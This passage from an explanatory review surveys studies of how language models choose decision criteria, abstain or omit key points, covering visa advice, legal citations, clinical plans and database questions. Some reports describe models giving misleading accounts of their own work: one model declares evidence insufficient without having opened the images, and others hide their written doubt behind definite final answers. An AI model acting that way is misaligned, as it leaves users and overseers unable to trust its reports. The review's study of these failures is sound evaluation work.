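|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with examples | 73.3% | 71.7% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| AHP in one set of instructions | 78.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| AHP in three steps | 70.0% | 66.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| AHP split among hand-designed agents | 61.7% | 68.3% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| AHP split among automatically created agents | 81.7% | 65.0% | not tested | not tested |

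Only GPT-4o-mini did better with AHP, and only with two versions of the method. At best it got five more answers right out of 60, which could easily be luck. The other three models did worse with every version of AHP than without it. All four models are small and now old, so the table is better evidence that a formal method can hurt a weak model than that it helps a strong one.

Better criteria did not make the answers more accurate, either. A fifth model compared each version's criteria with the students' and picked the closest match. The three-step version won most often for GPT-4o-mini, on 40 of 75 questions, although its answers were less accurate than those from the ordinary prompt. The students' combined list also had only two or three criteria for each type of question, so a model could match all of them and still miss something that matters to a court.

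The questions also do not suit the method. Which body of law applies to a contract has a right answer, and the benchmark took it from an existing legal test. AHP is meant for choices where reasonable people weigh the criteria differently. A high score shows that a model can classify legal questions, but not whether it can balance cost against safety.

### What counted as expert level

Other studies report much higher scores. In *One for All*, Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025) say that their models reach "human-expert-level" performance at rating suppliers, customer satisfaction and air quality. With plain prompts, two commercial models scored between 0.31 and 0.60 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Worked examples and step-by-step prompts raised the best scores to between 0.72 and 0.78. Three small open models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 after fine-tuning, which meant further training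 on 500 examples each.

The scores are impressive, but the researchers did not ask human experts to rate the same cases, so nobody knows what score an expert would have got. The standard for suppliers was a scoring scheme based on AHP and a related method. For customer satisfaction and air quality, it was the labels in public datasets, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe the customer satisfaction dataset as synthetic.

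The supplier scheme itself has faults. It sorts profit margins into five bands but has no band between 0.5 and 1, so a supplier with a margin of 0.7 fits nowhere. It also weights late delivery at 7.46% and on-time delivery at 4.45%, although better profit margins get higher weights. The delivery weights may be a mistake, but the same numbers appear in the prompt. A model that learned the scheme perfectly would reproduce both faults and score 100%.

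The scheme is also not very hard to learn, since its four delivery outcomes, five profit bands, four shipping modes and five markets make only 400 possible combinations. After training on 500 examples, a model could handle many cases by memorization. Fine-tuning for this purpose is still useful, because a firm with a settled scoring policy may want a model that applies it to free text, but applying a policy is a different skill from deciding whether it includes the right criteria.

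Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Park and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on documents about agricultural management and reported a correlation of 0.99 with experts' assessments. This is closer to a comparison with people, but correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a model that rated every option two points too high would still reach 1.00. If a decision depends on a minimum safety score, that error could let a dangerous option through.

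In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score local climate policies on nine quality-of-life criteria and two others. They then ranked the policies by how close each came to an ideal policy. The ranking roughly agreed with one based on scores from members of their lab, who worked from background notes. The researchers call this human scoring an "informed assessment". They conclude that the model's scores are good enough to start a discussion, and the comparison can't support much more than that. They also chose all the criteria in advance, so the study didn't test whether GPT-4 would leave any out.

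### How much people and models leave out

A model's list of criteria may be incomplete and still be better than what a person would write alone. In *Generating Objectives*, a 2008 study, people missed nearly half of the objectives that they later recognised as relevant. The study found this in three experiments and again in a case study of strategic planning at a high-tech firm, so the problem is not limited to volunteers with little at stake.

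The method may overstate the gap somewhat, because people shown a ready-made list can agree that an objective matters even if it would never have changed their choice. But participants rated the missing objectives highly, so most were probably not trivial.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found two reasons why people overlook objectives. Whole categories never occur to them, and they do not think deeply enough within the categories they do consider. Giving people the names of categories helped them list more objectives without lowering the quality. Challenging them to do better also helped, but only if they were warned that important objectives were missing. Both remedies take almost no effort, and a team could use them before it opens a chatbot.

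In the comparison by Simon and Siebert, the model's sets of objectives were incomplete, and they also included inessential and repeated objectives. A long list can therefore look more thorough than it is. According to Kogod School of Business' *Our Approach to Learning*, a page from Simon's university, the sets became smaller and more coherent when people supervised the work and had the model criticise and revise its list.

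*Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins*, from Siebert's university, MCI, describes a workflow based on the study. The team merges a human list of objectives with the model's list, the model improves the wording of individual objectives, and experts check that the set fits together. The decision-makers then review the result. Keeping the two lists separate at the start seems wise, because people who see the model's list first may simply tick off its items.

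Two lists can still miss the same criterion, so CritLens uses customer reviews as a third source. The software cuts the reviews into short passages and groups those with similar meanings. A model judges whether any current criterion covers each group, and the screen shows uncovered passages in grey. The user can circle a grey area and ask for a new criterion to cover it. In the printer purchase described earlier, the executive found the printhead problem this way. Thirteen rounds of changes raised coverage by about nine percentage points, to 68.3% of the passages. Full coverage is not the aim, because many reviews contain stories about delivery and other matters irrelevant to the choice.

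The tool is better at finding missing criteria than at scoring products on them. A printer's score for printhead reliability is the average star rating of the reviews that mention printheads. Those ratings are for the whole printer, so a customer who loves it but complains about clogging can wrongly raise its reliability score.

The evidence that CritLens helps is also limited. The executive and the professor in the two case studies had advised on its design. Eight students then tried it and rated its help with finding criteria between 3.4 and 4.1 out of 5. No comparison group used an ordinary chatbot, and nobody counted the criteria that the students still missed.

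The 2008 study and the one by Simon and Siebert measured completeness against different standards, so their results cannot show whether a person or a model leaves out more. A fair test would give the same decisions to people and to a current model, and check both sets of answers against a list that neither had seen.

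## Experiments that withhold what the decision needs

Reviewers of real decisions rarely know what information is missing, but a researcher who removes a fact on purpose can check whether the model's answer flags the gap or fills it. Experiments from October and November 2026 did this with immigration advice, court rulings and patients' symptoms. Another experiment, on database questions, counted the unstated choices for which models produced no question.

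### Questions that the material only partly covers

Mohammadi wrote five questions with three parts each, about UK immigration, studying abroad and software tools. In one, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the same applies to their family. The reference material covered one, two or all three parts, and some versions made a wrong guess easy. One version states that the applicant must pay and that family members have the same entitlement, but omits what the payment covers. It doesn't support the conclusion that healthcare is free for the whole family, though that conclusion is easy to draw.

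Varying the material produced 30 cases. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each case five times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged every part of every answer. Each model then repeated the test with a short added instruction to answer only from the reference material and to say when the material did not cover part of the question.

| Verdict | Haiku | Haiku with instruction | Llama | Llama with instruction |
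|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered part, unsupported claim made | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered part, unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered part, no answer given | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Without the instruction, the prompt only described the model as an advisory assistant and supplied the material. The 71% and 90% therefore show what these models do when nobody tells them how to use their documents, but are weak evidence of whether the models can withhold an answer. Haiku did no worse with the instruction, while Llama began to withhold some answers that its material contained.

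Haiku's rate of unsupported claims also varied by topic, from 40% on family rights to 97% on automated job applications, though each figure rests on only about 40 parts. A single trial is a poor test of a prompt. In earlier runs with randomness in the model's output turned off, one case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite verdicts in all three runs six days later.

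Most of the errors that remained after the instruction overstated points that the material did cover. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified no, and "most programmes require 6.5" in an English test became a requirement of 6.5. An applicant with a 6.0 might then give up on a course that would have accepted them. In a decision table with a veto, changing "most" to "all" can rule out an option.

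Overstatements are also hard to count. Mohammadi had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same answers that Haiku had judged first. With the instruction in place, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. Without the instruction, Haiku's judgments put the share of all parts handled correctly at 54% for Haiku and 44% for Llama. Sonnet's put it at 30% and 32%, so Haiku's ten-point lead disappeared. Most of the difference is probably due to Haiku being a more lenient judge. Added claims rose more in Haiku's answers than in Llama's, so Haiku may also have rated its own answers more generously, but the two models write differently, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

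The main result held when the judge changed. Sonnet found unsupported claims on 85% and 93% of uncovered parts without the instruction, and on 2% and 9% with it. But the experiment is a pilot. One person wrote all the cases and marking rules and did the only hand checks. The cases are also too easy to separate stronger models, since Haiku's score was nearly perfect with the instruction.

### Why a short instruction works, and what gets past it

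The applicant's question names three points, so the model only has to check the material for each one, and any careful reader can see what is missing. The instruction changes which response counts as acceptable. A model that would otherwise guess in order to be helpful can report the gap instead.

Some evidence suggests that models detect such gaps even when their answers do not show it. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have internal information about whether the problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. If the same holds for reference material, it would explain why one or two sentences can have such a large effect.

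Wrong material is much harder for models to handle than missing material. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to abstain if their passages did not contain enough information. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage had a false name in place of the right one, such as Anne Archer in a text about the singer Tami Lynn, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made little difference.

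The instruction is to check whether the passages contain an answer, and the altered passage does contain one. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *RefusalBench* that even large frontier models struggle to decline to answer when the context they receive is flawed. Setiawan cites their figure of under 50% accuracy on questions that involve several documents.

Documents that are related to the topic but lack the needed information can also lead to wrong answers. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that a search returns related passages without indicating whether they are enough to answer the question. It cites an earlier result in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones. A planner who gives the model a few loosely related reports may therefore make its answer worse.

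In the broadest test of abstention, *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 that nobody could properly answer as asked. Some had false premises, some had no known answer, and some lacked a necessary detail. One example gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but leaves out her weight. For three of the collections, the researchers took ordinary maths and science questions and deleted the background needed to answer them.

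Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with details missing, models almost never abstained when they should have. Extra training in reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on maths. The models often invented the missing background. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt, but their final answers were still definite, so a reader who saw only the answer would not see that doubt.

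A prompt that described when to abstain made models abstain more often without causing many needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, and they may be right, but a user with a contract to review will care more that it helps. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and their answers were marked by a small language model that was right about 88% of the time.

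### When the right answer is not on the list

The problem is harder in legal research, because the wrong candidates closely resemble the right one. US court opinions often cite an earlier case and summarise its holding, the point of law it decided, in brackets. The CaseHOLD test blanks out the summary and lists five possible holdings. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, added the option "none of these" to all 5,314 questions and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

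The test included six ordinary language models and four decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe released the first such decision model, Jev, in September 2026. Jev is built on a language model, but the company trains its probabilities against actual outcomes, so a user can choose how high the probability of "none" must be before the system abstains.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
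|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | ordinary | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | ordinary | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | ordinary | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | ordinary | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | ordinary | 81.1% | 2.6% |
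| GPT-4o-mini | ordinary | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also rejected the right holding in about one case in four. Both columns are needed to judge a model. An untrained Qwen3-8B, a small model that a law firm could run on its own computers, picked a wrong holding in only 21.8% of the altered questions, a lower rate than any in the table. But it also answered "none" to 58.1% of the questions that had a right answer.

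Gemini recognised 62.2% of the questions without a right answer. The best decision model recognised 57.7% when its cut-off was set so that it abstained needlessly as often as Gemini. The table therefore does not show that decision models are better at detecting a missing authority. Their advantages are that users can adjust them and that they are cheaper. Gemini cost about 66 cents per thousand questions, and pplx-decider cost just over one cent.

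An ordinary model's stated confidence is not a substitute for those probabilities. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of the cases where none was correct, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Abstaining when its stated confidence was below 90% removed many of the wrong picks, but choosing such a cut-off requires questions with known answers.

A warning might well lower the figures here, just as an instruction helped with the visa questions. Demir tried only one prompt, which asked which holding the citing court gave. Although it listed "none" among the options, that wording suggested that one of the holdings was right. The models also ran on a low reasoning setting. But the gap is harder to spot than in a three-part question, because it takes legal judgement to see that a plausible holding does not fit the passage.

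### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

A second model can check the first. Under the agreement rule, the user accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option, and a person reviews the rest. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with pplx-decider on 3,720 of the questions.

| Outcome | Gemini alone | With the agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation accepted | 18.4% | 9.4% |
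| Needless review (the right holding was there) | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct outcome | 78.5% | 78.0% |

The rule halves the wrong citations for about 1% more in model costs, but it leads to more needless reviews. Per hundred questions, Gemini alone produces 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 needless reviews, while the pair produces 9.4 and 12.7. If one wrong citation is as bad as k needless reviews, the total harm is 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair. The rule is better when k is above about 1.08, and k is far higher than that for a lawyer whom a court could fine.

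The workload is heavier than the table suggests, because flagging a question with no right holding counts as correct even though someone still has to find the missing authority. About 31% of the questions had no right holding, and those that went unflagged make up at most 9.4% of all questions. The system therefore flagged at least 22% of all questions correctly and another 12.7% needlessly. A person would have to look at roughly 35% of the questions or more, compared with about 23% for Gemini alone. The experiment's design set the 31%, and nobody has measured how often the right authority is missing in practice.

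Agreement between two models is weak evidence when both are prone to the same mistake. In one altered question, about whether a court could give an appellant a better remedy in hindsight, all six ordinary models chose the same wrong holding, so a check for agreement between any two of them would have accepted it. Three of the four decision models answered "none", which is a good reason to pair models of different types.

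Setiawan tested a related check on the passages with planted errors. The check compared each model's answer from the passages with its answer from memory. It reduced the share of misleading questions that the models answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. A less strict check used a separate model to look for contradictions between the passages and the remembered answer. It kept more of the correct answers but failed when the remembered answer and the altered passage contained the same error.

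### What current frontier models do

Demir and Mohammadi mostly used small or cheap models. Tests of stronger models from late 2026 had very different results, depending on whether the model could detect that something was missing.

*EarthRecord* (2026) has models use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land use. Twelve of its questions lack the evidence for an answer, and each model attempted them three times. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, and ten models abstained in at least 30. Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five.

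Astra's perfect score looks less impressive because it also abstained in 38.8% of runs on questions that asked it to recognise something in the images. It usually did so after two steps, and in 95% of those cases it had not opened an image. Opus abstained on only 4.2% of the same type of question. A planner who got Astra's answer would read that the evidence was insufficient, when the model had usually not looked at it.

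In a test built like the legal one, current models did much worse. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, with and without the right answer among the options. Every question also let the model abstain. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average.

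| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

The models had to answer from memory, without the papers behind the questions. A model that has not learned how deep the permafrost thawed at one site cannot detect that the correct depth is missing, so missing knowledge explains part of the small change. Astra's 63% may therefore be fairly sensible, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.2% looks reckless, since only about 29% of the answers it gave across both versions were right. Language models wrote and vetted the questions, and no Arctic scientist checked them, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

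The newest models still differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers correct and a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and did not fully answer about 9%. Of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to more than half. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share was 4%. A model can be cautious without much knowledge, since the tiny LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest share, at 8%.

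### Decide, ask or defer

Asking a good question might advance a decision that abstaining would leave unresolved. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave models three choices for a patient's record: decide on a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or defer to a clinician. They showed the models records for 50 synthetic patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available information, for a total of 200 states. Nothing in the prompt indicated how much information was missing.

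The three models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, disagreed on which action to take in 137 of the 200 states. They disagreed even when the record was complete, in 37 of 50 cases. Gemini gave a diagnosis for 92% of the complete records, while Qwen asked for more information on half of them, although there was none left to give. Whether a patient gets a diagnosis or another question therefore depends heavily on which model the clinic uses.

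To find out whether asking helped, Yang and Wu looked at the 105 states in which Qwen asked and at least one item was still unrevealed. In one run, Qwen picked an item from a list of the unanswered questions, and in a parallel run it received a random item from the same list.

| After the new information | Item chosen by Qwen | Random item |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
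| Share of diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

The chosen items may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but the difference is borderline. There is no good evidence that they made its diagnoses more reliable. In the 81 states where the two items differed, the chosen one led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times.

Qwen also did the whole test with only two options, to decide or abstain. The following counts come from the published percentages.

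| Outcome over 200 states | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

When Qwen had the option to ask for more information, it made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. On complete records, wrong diagnoses fell by seven, largely because Qwen so often asked for information that did not exist. They must therefore have risen by five on the incomplete records, where asking was supposed to help.

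The experiment put Qwen at a disadvantage by allowing only one question, where a doctor would ask several, and by ending the case after a request that nobody could fulfil. The dataset gives the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right action at each stage, so deferring might have been wise in some of the 92 states without a diagnosis. GPT ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the disagreement between models. Still, a hospital should not assume that adding an "ask" option will make its system safer.

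### The choices that nobody mentions

All these tests included some hint that information was missing. The visa applicant had asked about it, the legal question included "none of these" as an option, and Qwen had a list of questions to choose from. A person making a real decision may have no such hint.

*Asking but Missing* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing that situation. In it, models turn 1,534 plain-language questions about databases into short programs, and a reference program defines the right result for each question. Many questions leave a choice open. For example, "Which districts had the most withdrawals?" could refer to the number of withdrawals or the total amount of money withdrawn.

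Each model listed the choices it considered open and asked about them before writing a program. A second model, which could see the reference program, answered in plain words. Accuracy rose for all 12 models, for example from 72.4% to 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but many errors remained. In the four models the researchers examined closely, the most common cause of the remaining failures was a choice the model had never asked about. This accounted for between 38.6% (Qwen3-Max) and 72.2% (Gemini) of those failures.

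One task was to find the school in Contra Costa County, California, with the most test takers. The model Qwen3.6-27B asked which column to use for the county, how to handle ties, which school name to display and how to treat missing numbers. These were sensible questions, and it followed the answers. But it did not ask whether to exclude summary rows, which had no school name, so its program returned a blank instead of the right answer, Dougherty Valley High.

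A blank is easy to notice, but if the summary row had carried a label that looked like a school, the user would have had a plausible wrong answer and four careful questions that seemed to support it. About 84% of the questions that models asked in failed cases concerned a choice that mattered, so a user has little reason to suspect that another important question is missing.

Models ask about a choice more often when the input hints at it. Across the failed cases, the four models raised 81.5% of the choices that the wording of the question hinted at. They raised 43% of the choices that had no clue in the question, the description of the data or the background notes. Those are also the choices that a user was least likely to think of.

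The models did better when Hu and colleagues gave them a checklist of five things to consider: which data to use, which records to include, how to calculate the result, what form the answer should take, and what to do about missing values and other special cases.

| Model | No questions | Free questions | Questions with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.9% | 48.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59.9% | 63.9% | 77.8% |
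| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.1% | 65.2% | 75.0% |

For each model, the checklist added more than the free questions had. Some of this gain would disappear in real use. The researchers built the checklist from failures on the same database questions, so it fits them unusually well. Every extra question also got an answer consistent with the reference program, whereas a real user may not know the answer or may never have thought about it. A language model sorted the failures by cause, and when two people sorted 120 of them, their joint verdict matched the model's on 84%.

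Asking more questions does not guarantee accuracy either. In their failed cases, Qwen3-Max raised 82% of the relevant choices and Gemini 67%, yet Gemini answered more questions correctly overall. Qwen3-Max more often asked the right question but still failed, because the answer it got was too vague or the program did not follow it.

None of these experiments tested whether telling a model to answer only from the material helps when nobody has raised the relevant point. The instruction seems unlikely to help, because if the clinic table has no row for flood risk, a model can follow it fully and still leave flooding out.

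A ban on outside knowledge might even do harm. A model has probably learned in training that building on a flood plain is a bad idea, and the ban could stop it from mentioning this. The city would do better to have the model first use everything it has learned to list what the choice of clinic site depends on, and only then restrict the scores to the documents. The database results give some support for prompting with a checklist at the first step, but a checklist made from past failures will cover only the kinds of omission that somebody has already caught.

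## Tests scored point by point against a reference list

To find what a particular treatment plan left out, researchers list the points that a good answer to each case should contain and check every answer against the list. A general checklist can give a model the kinds of choice to consider, but it isn't specific enough to show these omissions.

An ordinary accuracy score measures only what an answer states. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* tested five chatbots on questions about rectal prolapse. Experts judged 69 of the 75 answers completely accurate and found no substantive factual error in any of them. But six of the 50 answers that could be checked for critical omissions had one. Five of the six came from DeepSeek, though ten answers each are too few to rank the chatbots.

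Checking sources does not reveal such gaps, as in the clinic example, and *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) makes the same point about medical tools. Without a reference list, a second model does not help much either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that better prompts did not make model judges usable for detecting missing facts.

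With a list, the calculation is simple. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* uses this formula:

omission rate = 1 − (required points in the answer ÷ all required points)

If the list gives fever, cough and fatigue as symptoms of flu and the answer mentions only fever and cough, the omission rate is 1 − 2/3, or 33%.

This formula treats every point as equally important. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes work by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered administrative and communication points well but often left out urgent ones, such as sending a patient to emergency care. On a ten-point list, an answer that covers nine routine points but leaves out calling an ambulance would score 90%.

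### How NOHARM scores a treatment plan

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) is a 2026 benchmark that takes severity into account. It comes from ARISE, a research team led by physicians at Stanford and Harvard. The cases are based on electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. The team selected ten cases in each of ten specialties and changed details to hide the patients' identities. Each of the 100 cases also has ten variants with extra details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

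To build the lists, the team asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on each case. A physician, helped by two models, merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action independently, producing 12,747 ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Error | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
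| 9 | Should be recommended | Leaving it out | Severe |
| 8 | Should be recommended | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Should be recommended | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3 | Should not be recommended | Recommending it | Mild |
| 2 | Should not be recommended | Recommending it | Moderate |
| 1 | Should not be recommended | Recommending it | Severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If only one or two did, it counts as moderate. The physicians' ratings for an action fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time, so they mostly agreed on what to do.

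The overall score combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes, and precision is the share of the plan's actions that are appropriate. In both, a mild action counts 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24.

Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions: one severe (weight 24), two moderate (8 each) and four mild (1 each), for a total weight of 44. A plan that includes everything except the severe action covers six of the seven actions (86%), but its weighted recall is 20/44, or 45%. A plan with just the severe action and one moderate action covers two of the seven (29%), but its weighted recall is 32/44, or 73%.

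If the longer plan also recommends one moderately harmful action, its precision is 20/28, or 71%. The score, known as F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.71 × 0.45 / (0.71 + 0.45) = 0.56

The team chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 because they kept the ranking of models stable, not as a medical judgement. Because the score is a weighted sum, enough good advice elsewhere can offset a severe omission. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* recommends capping the score of any answer that leaves out a safety-critical point, much like setting a minimum safety score for a building.

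### What NOHARM found

The team tested 20 general-purpose models and four clinical systems that search medical references before answering. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and their share was higher among the weaker models.

Doing nothing could have led to a severe error in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst system, so even that system was better than no advice. But doing nothing can only cause errors of omission, so only about 37% of the cases contain an action that it would be a severe error to omit. This makes the worst system's 24.6% a poorer result than it seems.

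In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Its plan included detailed monitoring instructions, which could easily make it look careful.

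The harm rates are probably too high in one respect. The language model that matches each plan to the list agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but it read the plans very strictly. The team says it often counted an action as omitted when the plan implied it without stating it. For example, a plan that starts a drug known to damage the liver may imply blood tests without listing them. An experienced doctor would order them anyway, but a hurried one who copied the plan might not.

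Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a general doctor might not consider part of the answer either. Removing categories of action, including counselling, barely changed the ranking of the systems. NOHARM is therefore better evidence of which systems omit more than of how often patients would be harmed. The team warns against reading its rates as real-world event rates.

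### Clinical systems against general models

The clinical systems scored better overall than the leading general models. This supports giving a model medical references to search, but *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the version in *Nature Medicine* compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, calls the study contested and notes that there is little independent evidence on whether either type of tool improves patients' health.

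The tests may reward different things, since a model can know the answer to a medical question without writing a complete plan. The prompt also affected results in NOHARM, where the general models did best when asked for a complete plan. Many clinical systems did better without that request, probably because their makers had already written similar instructions. Some of the clinical systems' advantage may therefore come from their instructions rather than their references. A doctor using a general model should at least ask for a complete plan.

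Companies have been quick to advertise their rankings. In *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, Mullie (2026), who works for Doximity, promotes its product's first place. But the NOHARM team found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical systems, so the ranking gives a hospital no good reason to choose one of them over another.

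### When a second model reviews the plan

The NOHARM team ran a randomized study of physicians and also tested whether models could improve their own or one another's plans. In self-review, a model revised its own plan. In a chain, a second model revised the first model's plan. In an ensemble, several models wrote plans independently and another model combined them.

The gains from adding models depended on having a strong model do the final review, and a badly chosen team could do worse than a single model. A hospital that used a cheap model to revise an expensive model's plans might therefore pay for a revision that made the plans worse.

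Reviewing another model's plan raised the score by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review when the final reviewer and team size were the same. The researchers suggest that models from different companies make partly different errors, so one can catch what another missed. This fits the legal citation test, in which different types of model were less likely to share a mistake. But the gain was small, and the choice of final reviewer affected the score more.

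### Right verdicts with missing grounds

In law and administration, a verdict can be right while the reasons for it are incomplete. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two answers correctly reject the same claim. One rejects it because the claimant missed a deadline, overlooking a valid waiver of that deadline. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover it. Both get full marks for accuracy, but the first answer's reasoning would also reject a valid claim.

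Zhao and colleagues tested six models with questions about whether a policy applies, what a contract implies, whether a case meets administrative rules, and whether a basketball transaction is allowed. The models wrote 86,784 answers to 904 prompts. A language model extracted the stated reasons from each answer, and a program then checked whether the answer used the required rules, judged every required condition correctly, supported those judgements with evidence, combined them properly and reached the right verdict. An answer had to pass all five checks to count as complete.

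| Model | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with incomplete grounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 43.9% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 24.8% |

On average, 40.2% of correct verdicts had incomplete grounds. This was less common in more accurate models, but a quarter of the best model's correct verdicts still had incomplete grounds. More than a third of the incomplete answers failed at least two of the checks on rules, conditions, evidence and combination. The most common problem was failing to use a rule or using it wrongly.

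These figures measure completeness, so they do not show that 40% of the reasoning was faulty. If an applicant must meet four conditions and clearly fails one, a person can reject the application without judging the other three. RGDT-Bench counts that answer as incomplete if its reference requires a judgement on all four. This is too strict for a quick decision but reasonable for one that somebody may appeal, because a tribunal that overturns the stated ground will want to know about the other conditions.

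The average falls only to 35.7% if we ignore failures to combine the conditions properly, so the strict standard for combining them is not the main reason for the gap. The labels are imperfect, but three experts' combined judgement agreed with them on 87% of a sample.

Asking for complete reasons helped very little. Zhao and colleagues told the models to state every condition, every applicable rule, the evidence and how these fit together. This lowered the share of correct verdicts with incomplete reasons by 2.0 percentage points when the models wrote in prose and by 1.3 points when they filled in a form. Neither change was statistically significant.

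A short instruction worked much better in the visa experiment, but there the applicant's question already named the three points. In RGDT-Bench, the models had to work out which conditions mattered. An instruction to cover everything does not specify what to cover, and neither does a form field marked "conditions". Naming the conditions in the form would probably help more, but someone would have to identify them first.

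Among correct answers, the best of 18 existing automated evaluators was only slightly better than chance at telling those with complete grounds from those with incomplete grounds.

### Risk of bias, one criterion at a time

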